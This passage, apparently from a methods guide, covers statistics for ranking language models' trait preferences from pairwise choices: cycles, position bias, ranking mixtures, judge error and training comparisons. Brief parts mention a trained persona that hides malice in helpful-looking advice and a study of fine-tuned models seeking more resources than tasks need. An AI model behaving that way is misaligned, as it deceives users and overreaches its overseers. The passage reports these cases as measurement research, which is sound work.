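Some cycles may come from how the model chooses between traits. For example, its choice might depend on both how useful each trait would be for the request and how expressive the trait would make the reply.

| Trait | Usefulness | Expressiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Methodical | 4 | 2 |
| Supportive | 3 | 4 |
| Poetic | 2 | 6 |

If two traits differ by more than one point in usefulness, the model picks the more useful one. Otherwise it picks the more expressive one. It therefore chooses supportive over methodical and poetic over supportive, because the traits in each of those pairs are within one point of each other in usefulness. But it chooses methodical over poetic because they differ by more than one point, so applying the same rule to every pair produces a cycle.

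The psychologist Amos Tversky illustrated this rule, called a lexicographic semiorder, with job applicants who differ in intelligence and experience. An employer might care most about intelligence but ignore small differences in test scores, since the tests aren't perfectly reliable. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Tversky then tested whether people would make circular choices under conditions that encouraged the rule.

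Tversky used five gambles. Gamble a paid $5.00 with a probability of 7/24. Each later gamble paid 25 cents less but had a probability 1/24 higher, so the last one, gamble e, paid $4.00 with a probability of 11/24. The card for each gamble showed the payoff as a number and the probability only as the black part of a disc. Neighbouring discs looked nearly the same, so Tversky expected some people to choose between neighbouring gambles by payoff. The difference in probability was obvious when the gambles were far apart, and he expected the same people to choose the better odds in those cases.

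Tversky tested 18 Harvard students in a preliminary session and invited back the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each student chose between the two gambles in every pair 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier choices harder to remember. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, five of them significantly, and every violation went in the predicted direction. When Tversky explained transitivity to the students afterwards, they were almost certain that their choices had been transitive.

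Circular choices were less common when the gambles were spaced differently. In a single session with 36 other students, 13 met the criterion for circular choices with the original gambles, but only six did when Tversky doubled the steps in probability, and eight did when he made the steps in payoff smaller.

Because Tversky selected the eight students for their pattern of choices, the experiment shows that such cycles can occur but not how common they are. *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* (Birnbaum and Gutierrez, 2007) explains that Tversky's conclusion remained controversial because his statistical analysis didn't allow each participant a different true order. Regenwetter and colleagues re-examined data from Tversky's study and more than 20 others, and found about as many violations as chance would produce if people held consistent preferences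 that varied over time. Birnbaum (2010) found few people whose choices between gambles fitted any rule of Tversky's type. Such a rule could therefore explain a trait cycle, but a researcher shouldn't assume it does without a specific test.

One test is to name the criterion in the prompt, for example by asking the model to adopt whichever trait would make the reply more useful. If the model had been switching between attributes, the cycle should disappear. Its disappearance would be limited evidence, because the instruction may have replaced the model's own preference instead of making it consistent. Xu and colleagues gave their judge a checklist of criteria, and the number of inconsistent cases fell only from 68 to 64.

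A better test follows Tversky's design. The researcher picks five new traits whose scores, given by people beforehand, rise steadily on one attribute and fall on the other. The rule predicts that one attribute will decide choices between neighbours and the other will decide choices between distant traits, always in the same direction. Position bias and random tie-breaking don't predict that pattern.

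### Whether position bias counts as incoherence

Researchers disagree about how to describe a model whose cycles come from position bias. *AI Revealed Preferences* counts cycles in the raw choices and treats them as incoherent whatever their source. On this view, the model's behaviour is what matters, and users never use a version without position bias because every list of options has an order.

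A cycle also creates a practical risk called a money pump. Someone who controls the order of the options could lead a model from methodical to supportive, then to poetic and back to methodical, charging a small fee at each step. The model would end up with the trait it started with, having paid three fees. It would lose the same amount whether its preferences are circular or it just tends to take the first option.

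Buchanan and Foster instead separate how coherently models judge the content of the options from how sensitive they are to features that should be irrelevant. After correcting for position, they found that models rarely formed cycles and never preferred a portfolio that was worse in both respects. Changing the letters attached to the options, or adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse than the other two, could still change a close decision. A model can thus have a fairly stable order of preference and still be easily swayed by irrelevant features when options are similar in value.

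Their results also suggest a limit to the money pump. Position decided none of the 1,260 comparisons in which one option was clearly better, so a fee large enough to make an option clearly worse should stop the trade. Small fees could still add up over many rounds, particularly between options the model values about equally.

The raw cycle rate also depends on how the researcher arranges the prompts. Suppose a model always picks the first of two traits. With three traits, the cycle rate is 0% if the pairs follow a fixed order (A or B, A or C, B or C) and 100% if they form a loop (A or B, B or C, C or A), so the rate doesn't measure the model's preferences.

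A trait profile is better based on the corrected choices, because its ratings are meant to show which traits the model favours. The size of the position bias is best reported alongside the ratings as a separate result. The raw choices matter more for a model that will choose from lists on someone's behalf, provided the test uses the same kinds of lists the model will be given in practice.

### The order of the re-runs

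The re-runs work best in a fixed order, with each correction staying in place for the later steps.

1. Swap the positions. Run each pair equally often in both orders, and vary the order of the trait names in the judge's prompt separately.
2. Fix the messages. Use the same set for all three pairs, for example 48 messages that each appear once in each order, which gives 96 choices per pair.
3. Change the judge. Relabel the replies from the second step with another language model, and have people label a sample.
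4. Allow "neither". This step comes late because it changes the task, and the results are no longer directly comparable with the original ones.
5. Repeat the test on new messages with a different wording of the instruction. The researcher noticed the original cycle because it looked striking, so chance probably exaggerated it.

At each step, the researcher should compare the sum of the log-odds around the loop before and after the change. A cycle can stop being significant by chance when the two sums are nearly equal, so a loss of significance alone doesn't show that the change weakened the cycle. A cycle with win rates of 2/3 has a sum of 2.08. If the change removes this cycle completely, the drop in the sum is about four times its standard error with 96 choices per pair in each run. A cycle with win rates of 55% has a sum of only 0.60, and each run needs about 520 choices per pair for an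 80% chance of detecting that the cycle has disappeared.

If the cycle remains after all five steps, the main candidate explanations are Tversky's rule and a mixture of orderings. Until further tests distinguish between these explanations, the profile should list the three traits as an unordered group and report the win rate for each pair.

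## When a ranking hides conflicting preferences

If a model has a mixture of trait rankings, the user's message might determine which one it uses for a given choice, or the model might use one at random. Ratings fitted to all the choices average over these rankings, so the ratings can be close together or clearly ordered even when the rankings conflict.

### Four sets of choices and their ratings

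With arrogant removed, the cyclic example has three traits: methodical beats supportive, supportive beats poetic, and poetic beats methodical, each in 30 of 45 choices. Each trait wins 30 choices against one opponent and 15 against the other, so all three have 45 wins and a rating of 1000. A model that chose at random would, on average, get the same ratings. Judging by its profile, the tested model would seem to have no preference among these traits, although it prefers one trait to the other by 2 to 1 in every pair.

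Three consistent rankings, each governing a third of the choices, produce exactly this cycle.

| Ranking | Methodical over supportive | Supportive over poetic | Poetic over methodical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methodical, supportive, poetic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Supportive, poetic, methodical | No | Yes | Yes |
| Poetic, methodical, supportive | Yes | No | Yes |
| Share of all choices | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

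This is Condorcet's paradox, named after the French mathematician who described it in 1785. Majorities of voters can form a cycle even when every voter has a consistent ranking. No ranking can agree with all three majorities in a cycle, so in any mixture of rankings the three win rates add up to at most 2. Here they add up to exactly 2, so every ranking in the mixture must agree with two of the majorities, and only the three rankings in the table do. If each win rate in the cycle were 75%, they would add up to 2.25, and no mixture of rankings could produce them.

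A model can have opposite preferences on different messages without producing a cycle. Suppose it ranks the traits methodical, supportive, poetic on half of the messages and poetic, supportive, methodical on the other half. Every pair then splits evenly and every rating is 1000. The tests for cycles find nothing, and neither does the likelihood-ratio test, because traits of equal strength would also produce even splits.

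A ranking can also put a debatable or even wrong trait first. Suppose the model chooses poetic over methodical 60% of the time, poetic over arrogant 60%, and methodical over arrogant 95%. Poetic wins both its match-ups, but its average win rate is 60%, while methodical's is 67.5%. With equal numbers of choices per pair, the ratings rank the traits by average win rate, with methodical at 1091, poetic at 1052 and arrogant at 856. These ratings predict that the model will choose poetic over methodical only 44% of the time, instead of 60%.

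If a mixture of rankings governs these choices, poetic must usually rank either first or last among the three traits. Arrogant ranks above methodical only 5% of the time, so the order arrogant, poetic, methodical can account for at most 5% of choices. Poetic has the same win rate against both traits, so the order methodical, poetic, arrogant must be equally common. Poetic is therefore in the middle at most 10% of the time. It comes first in 55% to 60% of choices and last in 35% to 40%, but a rating of 1052 doesn't show this split.

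*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) points out that ranking by average win rate is called the Borda count in voting theory. Whether that order is the right one depends on how the profile will be used. This model ranks poetic first more often than any other trait, but methodical is the one it almost never ranks last.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) explains that pooled choices can't reveal the average strength of a preference either. Suppose the model strongly favours poetic on 60% of messages and methodical on the rest. If the log-odds are 5 in either direction, the average is 1 in poetic's favour, and if they are 10, the average is 2. Poetic's win rate is about 60% in both cases.

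### A test on seven language models

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young looked for such mixtures in seven models with downloadable weights, using four tasks with 50 items each. The models chose which of two jokes was funnier, which of two pedestrians a driverless car should sacrifice (from the Moral Machine experiment), which of two American cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each model compared all 1,225 pairs in each task several times, in both orders and with four wordings of the prompt.

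Before fitting any mixture, they tested whether a single scale could explain the choices. Their test measures violations of strong stochastic transitivity:

1. Sort the items by average win rate.
2. For each triple i, j, k in that order, calculate max(pᵢⱼ, pⱼₖ) − pᵢₖ, where pᵢⱼ is the share of choices that i wins against j. Count negative values as zero.
3. Average the results over all triples to get the transitivity deficit.
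4. Fit a curve that turns gaps in average win rate into win probabilities. The curve can have any shape as long as a bigger gap never lowers the probability.
5. Simulate 1,000 data sets from the curve and compare their deficits with the real one.

The real deficit was larger than chance would explain for nearly every model and task. It remained significant within each wording and order, so neither position bias nor the mixing of prompts can account for all of it. Its size varied widely. The typical excess over the simulations was 9.2 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine, but only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations.

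The test rejects a single scale on which every item has the same kind of noise. It doesn't rule out a single underlying ranking, because items with unequal noise, as in the extended version of Thurstone's model, can also violate strong transitivity. The test can also miss conflicts. In the example with poetic and arrogant, sorting by average win rate puts methodical first, and the deficit is zero.

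Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of Bradley-Terry models:

P(i over j) = Σₖ πₖ × [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + e^−(sᵢₖ − sⱼₖ))]

Here πₖ is the share of choices that ordering k governs, sᵢₖ is the strength of item i in that ordering, and αₖ is the share of those choices that the model makes by tossing a coin. The fit allows up to five orderings but favours fewer. To summarise the result, they calculate the effective number of orderings:

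effective number = e^(−Σ πₖ ln πₖ)

Three equal shares give 3, while shares of 90% and 10% give only 1.4. An asterisk in the table marks a fit that didn't converge properly.

| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
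| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Human votes | 2.57 | – | – | – |

The human votes on the Moral Machine split into three orderings. The largest, with 59% of the weight, protects children and pregnant women, and another, with 26%, protects law-abiding people of high status. Gemma 4 31B has only one ordering, which resembles the largest human one, with a rank correlation of 0.68.

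When a model's answers to a factual question produce several orderings, the cause is more likely to be confusion than conflicting values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest American city, 41st in its main ordering but third in two others with a combined weight of 41%. A trait's rank could also vary between orderings if the model understood the trait word differently from one reply to the next.

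In most cases, the mixture predicted new pairs at least as well as both an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit and a single ordering plus coin tosses. Chawla and colleagues tested this by leaving out a fifth of the pairs at a time. The gains were largest on the Moral Machine and half-lives, and small or absent on jokes and city populations. The researchers attribute the small or absent gains to choices that follow nearly a single ordering, but their own results show several effective orderings for five of the seven models on jokes and for four on city populations.

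The mixture's better predictions are evidence that one number per item is too few. They are weaker evidence for separate orderings, because the comparison didn't include a model that represents cycles directly. The mixture also leaves some violations unexplained. On half-lives, OLMo 3 7B had a deficit 7.7 points above the simulations, one of the largest in the study, yet the fit found only one ordering. Either the fit missed other orderings or something else caused the violations.

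The study also compared the orderings of different models. On the Moral Machine, Qwen 3.6 35B and GPT-OSS 20B had similar overall rankings, but some of their separate orderings disagreed. DeepSeek-R1 14B and GPT-OSS 20B had dissimilar overall rankings, but some of their orderings agreed. Each model has up to five orderings, so comparing two models involves up to 25 pairs, and a few matches could easily arise by chance.

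The main reason for caution is the method's limited accuracy. Chawla and colleagues tested it on simulated choices with known orderings and report that it works for up to four orderings but gets worse with five. The simulations they list had one, two, three or five orderings, so the claim about four has no direct support. The method also failed when coin tosses decided most choices, or when there were many similar orderings. Four results in the table are above 4, close to the maximum of five, and are probably the least reliable.

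They acknowledge that no independent evidence confirms the orderings, and that noise shared between comparisons could look like a mixture. None of the tasks involved character traits. A trait test may be more prone to mixtures because its messages vary, while each of these tasks repeated essentially the same question.

### What win rates can't identify

Different mixtures of preference orderings can produce identical win rates. One model might use the ordering methodical, supportive, poetic half the time and its reverse the other half, while another does the same with methodical, poetic, supportive and its reverse. Both models split every pair of traits evenly, so their profiles are the same even though they have no ordering in common.

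Three traits have six possible orderings but only three pairwise win rates, so many different sets of shares for the orderings usually fit the same win rates. Sher, Fox and colleagues faced this problem when studying consumers in *Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings over Discrete Choices*, and used linear programming to bound the probability of each ordering. If all three win rates are 50%, the share of any one ordering could be anything from 0% to 50%. The bounds can also be narrow, as with how often poetic comes first in the earlier example.

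Stronger assumptions can make it possible to recover conflicting preferences from win rates. In *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) assume that the choices come from a mixture of exactly two Bradley-Terry models. For n traits, this mixture has 2(n − 1) strengths and one share to estimate, or 2n − 1 unknowns. The four traits in the running example give seven unknowns but only six win rates, which is too few to determine the mixture. Five traits give nine unknowns and ten win rates. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with five or more traits, exact win rates almost always determine both sets of strengths and their shares. They don't settle whether this is true for mixtures of three or more models.

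*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) distinguishes strict identifiability, where every mixture has a unique solution, from generic identifiability, which allows a vanishingly small set of exceptions. An equal mixture of two models with opposite strengths is one exception, because it gives 50% for every pair however large the strengths are. Mixtures close to an exception are also very hard to estimate from a limited number of choices.

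*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reports that pairwise choices can't, in general, identify the distribution of preferences in a mixed group, and that doing so requires rankings of at least three options. This is compatible with the theorem for two Bradley-Terry models, which holds only because it fixes both the number of components and their form.

Passing the mixture test from the previous sections is weak evidence for a mixture, because random choices pass it too. In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) asked 20 language models to choose between gambles at different temperatures. Raising the temperature brings the probabilities of the two answers closer together. From the lowest temperature to the highest, the average number of tests passed rose from 25.2 to 28.1 out of 30. They attribute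 the rise to more random choices, not to more coherent preferences.

### Choices that share a context

In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) show that an even split among human annotators has at least three explanations. Everyone may be choosing at random, half may firmly prefer each option, or everyone may be undecided and forced to answer. Repeating a choice on the same message can distinguish a stable split from random choices.

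Saravanan and colleagues prove that two answers from the same annotator separate the firm split from the other two explanations:

persistent disagreement = 2 × (disagreement between annotators − disagreement within an annotator)

In a trait test, messages replace annotators. Suppose methodical and poetic each win half the time, so two choices on different messages disagree half the time. If two choices on the same message disagree only 10% of the time, persistent disagreement is 0.8, close to its maximum of 1. If choices on the same message also disagree half the time, persistent disagreement is zero. With 48 messages, each used twice, the 10% same-message disagreement rate would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points. A "neither" option can then distinguish random choices from forced ones.

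The dense run allows a similar check without new data if every message appears once for each pair. The researcher counts the messages for which the three choices among methodical, supportive and poetic form a cycle.

| Overall win rates | Cyclic messages if each message fixes a ranking | Cyclic messages if the choices are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Each trait beats the next 2/3 of the time | 0% | 33% |
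| Every pair splits evenly | 0% | 25% |

If the judge mislabels one reply in ten, the 0% becomes about 9%. With 96 messages, that is still easy to tell apart from 25% or 33%. So this check can reveal the two opposite rankings that every test on the overall win rates missed.

Both checks assume that the message determines the ranking. If the model picks a new ranking for each reply, two replies to the same message are no more alike than replies to different messages. The researcher would then need several choices within one conversation, but earlier choices can affect later ones. When Song and colleagues showed 12 models a record of their ten latest choices, the average number of sets consistent with a mixture fell from 26.4 to 16.7 out of 30, and the number that met weak stochastic transitivity fell from 22.7 to 11.1.

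A model can be asked to rank three or more traits in one answer instead of making a sequence of choices. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) argue that when the preferences behind the choices are hidden, data should be collected on three options at a time. One such ranking from each of the two evenly split models described earlier would tell them apart, because one always puts supportive in the middle and the other always puts poetic there.

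In a trait test, the model could write its ranking on a removable first line, as with the "neither" option, and then reply in the style of its top trait. But the judge could confirm only the top choice, so the rest of the ranking would be self-description, which has the weaknesses that led researchers to observe replies instead.

### Ratings that represent cycles directly

Instead of assuming several rankings, a researcher can give each trait extra numbers that describe its place in a cycle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, do this for reward models. With two extra dimensions, their formula amounts to giving each trait an ordinary strength s and a direction φ on a circle:

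log-odds of i over j = (sᵢ − sⱼ) + c × sin(φⱼ − φᵢ)

The number c sets the strength of the cyclic part. The model reproduces the three-trait cycle when methodical, supportive and poetic have equal strengths and are placed at 0°, 120° and 240°. The sine of each 120° step is 0.87, so a c of 0.80 gives log-odds of 0.69, or odds of 2 to 1. The ordinary strengths still give the ranking, and the directions show which traits depart from it.

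The strengths are necessary even when the cycle is the main interest. In the four-trait version, arrogant loses to every trait in the cycle. Directions on one circle can't represent this alone, because the traits that beat arrogant must all lie in the same half of the circle, while a cycle has to go all the way round. Huang and colleagues prove that adding dimensions helps, but that for any fixed number of dimensions, some cycles can't be represented together with an option that beats every member. A separate strength solves this by moving that option up or down the scale.

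A cyclic rating and a mixture can both match the 2-to-1 cycle perfectly, so we can't tell from the win rates which one is right. The cyclic rating can also represent a cycle with win rates of 90%, which no mixture can produce. But it can't reveal two opposite rankings that combine into even splits, because its strengths and its cyclic part are then all zero. It describes the table of wins more fully but doesn't explain where the wins came from. The count of cyclic messages is better evidence of their source.

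*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* found that extra dimensions help only when the data is dense. Fitting 20 traits on one circle means estimating about 40 numbers from 190 pairs, which is manageable with 96 choices per pair.

### When to publish a ranking

The decision depends on whether direct comparisons between pairs of traits agree with the order, and whether the order stays the same for different kinds of message, such as requests for instructions and requests for comfort.

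| Result of the checks | What to publish |
|---|---|
| The ratings predict left-out pairs about as well as they do in simulated data, no clear majority contradicts the order, and the order is similar for each main kind of message | The ranking |
| The order holds for most traits, but a few pairs contradict it or a few traits change places between kinds of message | The ranking with warnings that name those traits and give their win rates |
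| Contradictions run through the list, different kinds of message give opposing orders, or the cyclic part outweighs the ratings | Only the win table, split by kind of message where the results differ |

The cut-offs are partly a matter of judgement. A reasonable limit for the cyclic part is half of the sum of the squared log-odds, after subtracting the share expected from noise. Above that limit, the cycles explain more of the pattern than the ratings do. The calculation should again leave out traits that lose to everything.

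A majority is clear if it remains significant after correcting for the number of pairs. With 20 traits and 96 choices per pair, a trait needs to win about 69% of the choices against another. Poetic's 60% against methodical wouldn't qualify, and we would need about 330 choices between the two for an even chance of detecting a majority that size. A dense run that finds no contradictions may therefore have missed moderate ones.

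*Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* proposes reporting an "intransitivity ratio" with any ranking built from pairwise choices, as a measure of the ranking's quality. The ratio is useful if the researcher also reports the value expected from noise, but it can't replace the check on different kinds of message, because a model that follows one ranking on half the messages and the opposite ranking on the other half produces no more cycles in the pooled results than an indifferent model does.

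A researcher who has only a broad run can still publish the ranking, with a warning that the data are too sparse to show whether a single order fits. The profiles from Maiya and colleagues and from Krishna and colleagues both need this warning, because they average only one to three choices per pair.

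## Comparing profiles across models and before and after training

Researchers compare trait profiles to see how models from different developers differ or what training has changed in one model. Both comparisons need more care than reading a single profile, because each profile has its own sampling error and because a model that only expresses its traits more clearly can appear to have new preferences.

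### What the two trait studies found

Maiya and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B before and after training each of them into 11 personas. Before training, most traits had ratings near 1000. Qwen favoured the traits methodical and formal, Llama favoured colloquial, and Gemma favoured excitable and enthusiastic. Under the "most like to adopt" wording, Gemma's highest-rated trait was anxious.

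For each persona, they identified the five traits whose ratings rose most and the five whose ratings fell most. Training Llama on either the loving persona or the flourishing persona (a candid assistant that puts humanity's interests first) lowered the ratings of unpleasant traits such as "arrogant". The flourishing version put more weight on ethics and less on sycophancy, while the loving version became more contemplative and gentle. According to Lambert, the traits that rose most with the loving persona were "gentle" and "harmonious". Training on the misaligned persona, which hides malice in helpful-looking advice, made Llama more argumentative and less remorseful.

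After training on the loving persona, all three models' trait ratings spread out much more widely, which Maiya and colleagues interpret as a more "opinionated" assistant. The models' trait rankings also became more alike, with their average rank correlation rising from 0.44 to 0.87. Some convergence was to be expected because all three models learned the persona by imitating the same teacher, GLM 4.5 Air.

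Krishna and colleagues compared nine models from early 2026. Newer versions have since replaced most of them. The rank correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.76 and ranged from 0.64 for Qwen3 and Trinity-Mini to 0.91 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Six of the nine models ranked the trait "structured" first. Agreement was weakest for the traits ranked 51 to 100, and Krishna and colleagues conclude that models develop their distinct personalities in that range.

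The trait rankings for GPT-5.1 and OpenAI's older GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.83, but "poetic" fell from 29th to 124th and "patient" rose from 79th to 17th.

### Noise in the middle of the list

Even across nine runs of one unchanged model, ranks would vary most in the middle of the list, for the same reason that rank intervals are widest there. If true ratings follow the earlier bell curve, with a standard deviation of 150 points, 10,256 choices give each rating an error of about 33 points. The table compares the resulting rank noise with the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues found, using ranks 1 to 50 as the top band and ranks 101 to 144 as the bottom band. The last column gives the disagreement that remains after removing this noise, in rating points.

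| Band | Standard deviation of ranks, nine models | Expected from nine runs of one model | Remaining disagreement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 9 | 7 | 25 |
| Middle | 23 | 12 | 50 |
| Bottom | 16 | 7 | 65 |

Under these assumptions, noise accounts for about 30% of the variance in the middle ranks. If the true ratings had a standard deviation of only 100 points, noise would account for over half. But noise alone would then produce slightly more disagreement in the top ranks than the study found, so the wider spread is more plausible.

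Much of the disagreement over traits in the middle of the list reflects real differences between the models. The rank of "poetic" had a standard deviation of 37 across the nine models, about three times what noise would produce, and the standard deviations for "contemplative", "simplistic" and "playful" all exceeded 30.

The claim that models differ *most* in the middle is weaker. In rating points, the estimated disagreement is largest at the bottom, where a 50-point gap changes fewer ranks. In the caption to their analysis of the main patterns of variation, Krishna and colleagues also attribute most of the variance to traits the models rarely express. Averaging also makes disagreement show up in the middle. A trait's average rank can be near the top only if all nine models rank it there, so a trait that some models rank 10th and others 130th ends up in between.

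On the same bell curve, poetic's fall between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 corresponds to about 290 points and patient's rise to about 200. The difference between two independent ratings has an error of about 47 points, and with 144 traits to search through, a change should exceed about 170 points to count as clear. Both changes exceed that threshold, but mystical's fall from 111th to 136th, which corresponds to about 125 points, does not.

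### What a wider spread can mean

A model's ratings spread out when it chooses its favourite traits more consistently. They also spread out when the judge makes fewer mistakes, even if the model's choices stay the same. The table shows how random judge errors shrink the gap between two traits.

| True gap | 5% of replies mislabelled | 10% mislabelled | 20% mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 108 | 95 | 70 |
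| 241 | 210 | 182 | 131 |
| 361 | 301 | 253 | 176 |

If training made replies expressive enough to cut the judge's error rate from 20% to 5%, a recorded gap of 131 points would grow to 210. The model would look far more opinionated even though its choices had not changed. This could have happened with Maiya and colleagues' models, because their teacher was also the judge and may recognise traits more easily in prose that resembles its own.

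The persona can also affect the reply regardless of which trait the model picks. A model trained to be loving might choose blunt over gentle and still write a gentle reply, which the judge would label gentle. Ratings would then spread out because the model had become worse at following the instruction. If training changes the ratings as much under the "random" wording as under "most like to adopt", that is some evidence that the model's manner explains the change better than its preferences do.

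Running the earlier check on judge errors both before and after training can separate these explanations. In that check, the researcher tosses a coin to choose one trait from each pair and tells the model to adopt it. If the judge identifies the assigned traits equally often both times, its errors can't explain the wider spread. If it identifies them more often after training, the researcher can correct each set of choices for its own error rate. The check also shows which traits the judge tends to pick regardless of the instruction.

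Krishna and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from differences in spread between models. They found a correlation of 0.87 between how tightly a model's ratings cluster around the centre and how creative it is, and they describe models such as Ministral and Grok 4 Fast as comparatively creative, with a more neutral identity. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because creative traits score below assistant-like ones in all nine models, so anything that pulls every rating towards 1000 raises the creative scores. If all of GPT-5.1's gaps shrank by a quarter, its average creative rating would rise from 757 to about 818, but the order of its traits would stay the same.

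Comparing the ranks of creative traits or dividing each model's ratings by their standard deviation would avoid this problem. A model wouldn't look systematically more creative by rank just because its labels were noisier.

### Correlations between noisy profiles

Two profiles of the same model won't correlate perfectly, because each has its own errors. The correlation expected between repeat runs is the reliability:

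reliability = variance of true ratings / (variance of true ratings + error variance)

With a true standard deviation of 150 and an error of 33, the reliability is 22,500 / (22,500 + 1,089), or 0.95. Noise lowers the correlation between two different models by a known amount:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

If all nine models had a reliability of 0.95, the average correlation of 0.76 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.80, and the highest correlation, 0.91, would correspond to 0.95. These formulas apply to ratings, but they are a reasonable approximation for ranks.

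Krishna and colleagues don't report repeat runs, but a researcher can still estimate reliability from their published data by splitting one model's choices into two random halves, fitting ratings to each half, and correlating the two profiles. If the correlation is r, the reliability of the full profile is 2r / (1 + r). For example, a correlation of 0.91 would give a reliability of 0.95.

Noise can't easily explain the rise from 0.44 to 0.87 in the character-training study. For noise to explain it with 25,000 choices per model, the untrained models' true ratings would have to vary by only about 20 points, roughly the error in a single rating. The favourites that Maiya and colleagues report are also similar in meaning, such as excitable and enthusiastic, which random errors wouldn't produce. The models probably converged, although the size of the increase is uncertain.

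A shared judge has the opposite effect and makes models look more alike. Suppose two models have unrelated preferences, each with a standard deviation of 100 points, and the judge's bias adds the same pattern to both profiles, with a standard deviation of 60 points. The two profiles would then correlate at 3,600 / 13,600, or 0.26. Relabelling the replies with a different judge can reveal this effect, but repeat runs with the same judge can't.

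### A before-and-after comparison

The best available model for this procedure comes from research on safety. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two small models on medical advice and measured changes in tendencies such as seeking more resources than a task needs. Kaplan treats the test as a measuring instrument, which has to show no change when nothing has changed. A comparison of trait profiles can follow the same approach:

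1. Before collecting any data, write down which traits the training should raise, which it should lower and which it should leave alone.
2. Fix the trait list, the pairs, their order, the user messages, the wording of the instruction, the judge and the sampling settings.
3. Run the original model twice. The differences between these runs show how much apparent change is noise.
4. Run the trained model on the same trials, along with a control version trained for just as long on neutral material.
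5. Run the assigned-trait control on the original and trained models.
6. Fit the ratings together and calculate an interval for each change.
7. Compare the changes with the predictions from the first step.

Kaplan ran the third step on 40 combinations of model and settings. On the self-interest questions, repeat samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% interval excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

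The neutral control matters because fine-tuning can change behaviour whatever its content. Kaplan mainly compared a model trained on harmful advice with one trained on correct answers to the same questions. For a loving persona, the equivalent control would be a model trained on replies that the teacher, GLM, gave without the persona. Comparing the two models would show how much of the new profile comes from the loving persona and how much from sounding like GLM.

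The settings in the second step should include whether the model reasons before it answers. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on material in which 75% of the answers were harmful. With reasoning off, the model gave the aligned answer to the self-interest questions 30 percentage points less often than its control. With reasoning on, the gap was about 1 point, which is within the noise. A trait comparison that tests only one setting could miss a change like this, so it is worth running both.

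The joint fit gives each trait a starting strength s and a change d:

log-odds of i over j = (sᵢ − sⱼ) + t × (dᵢ − dⱼ)

Here t is 0 for the original model and 1 for the trained one. The researcher compares three versions. The first sets every d to zero, which assumes training changed nothing. The second makes every d the same multiple of s, so all gaps widen or narrow by the same proportion, much as they would if the judge's error rate had changed. The third allows each trait its own change. There is good evidence that training reordered or reshaped the preferences only if the third fits clearly better than the second.

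The changes in ratings depend on what the researcher holds fixed. Suppose training multiplies the odds that the model in the four-trait example chooses supportive over each other trait by four, and changes nothing else.

| Trait | Before | After | Change, average of all four fixed | Change, average of the other three fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methodical | 1181 | 1120 | −60 | 0 |
| Supportive | 1060 | 1241 | +181 | +241 |
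| Poetic | 940 | 880 | −60 | 0 |
| Arrogant | 819 | 759 | −60 | 0 |

When the average rating is fixed at the usual 1000, training seems to have suppressed three traits, although the model's choices among those three are the same as before. Maiya and colleagues report that training suppressed the traits opposed to each persona, even though the persona descriptions focused on desired behaviour. In a list of 144 traits, fixing the average has only a small effect. If ten traits gain 200 points relative to the rest, the other 134 each fall by only 14. A larger fall is evidence of real suppression, provided that the overall spread of ratings hasn't widened.

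Fixing the average rating of several traits that training shouldn't affect shows changes in the other traits more clearly, as in the last column. But if training does affect those traits, it adds error to every other measured change, so the researcher should choose the traits in advance and use more than one or two.

The researcher should report confidence intervals for the changes in ratings rather than for each profile separately. In the example, supportive goes from about 120 points behind methodical to about 120 points ahead. With 45 choices per pair in each run, this 241-point change has a standard error of about 62 points and a 95% interval from 119 to 363. To estimate the interval, the researcher should resample whole messages, keeping both model versions' choices on each message together. If the two versions' errors have a correlation of 0.3 because they answered the same messages,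 the standard error of the change is about 16% smaller than it would be with independent errors.

Kaplan also reports the smallest change that a test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 times the error. With 25,000 choices per version and some lopsided pairs, a change in one trait's rating has an error of about 30 points. The smallest detectable change is about 83 points for a trait named in advance and about 130 points for a search through all 144 traits. A study that finds no significant change in "sycophantic" should state the largest change within its interval.

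Resampling can't show how much the result depends on one particular training run. Kaplan repeated some of the training with different random seeds and got results that agreed within their intervals. A trait study should likewise train at least two versions of the model.

Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel out in a before-and-after comparison as long as they affect both versions equally. This argument is weaker when the judge was also the teacher, so a study of character training should use a judge from a different model family from the teacher.

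### Rating models on one written constitution

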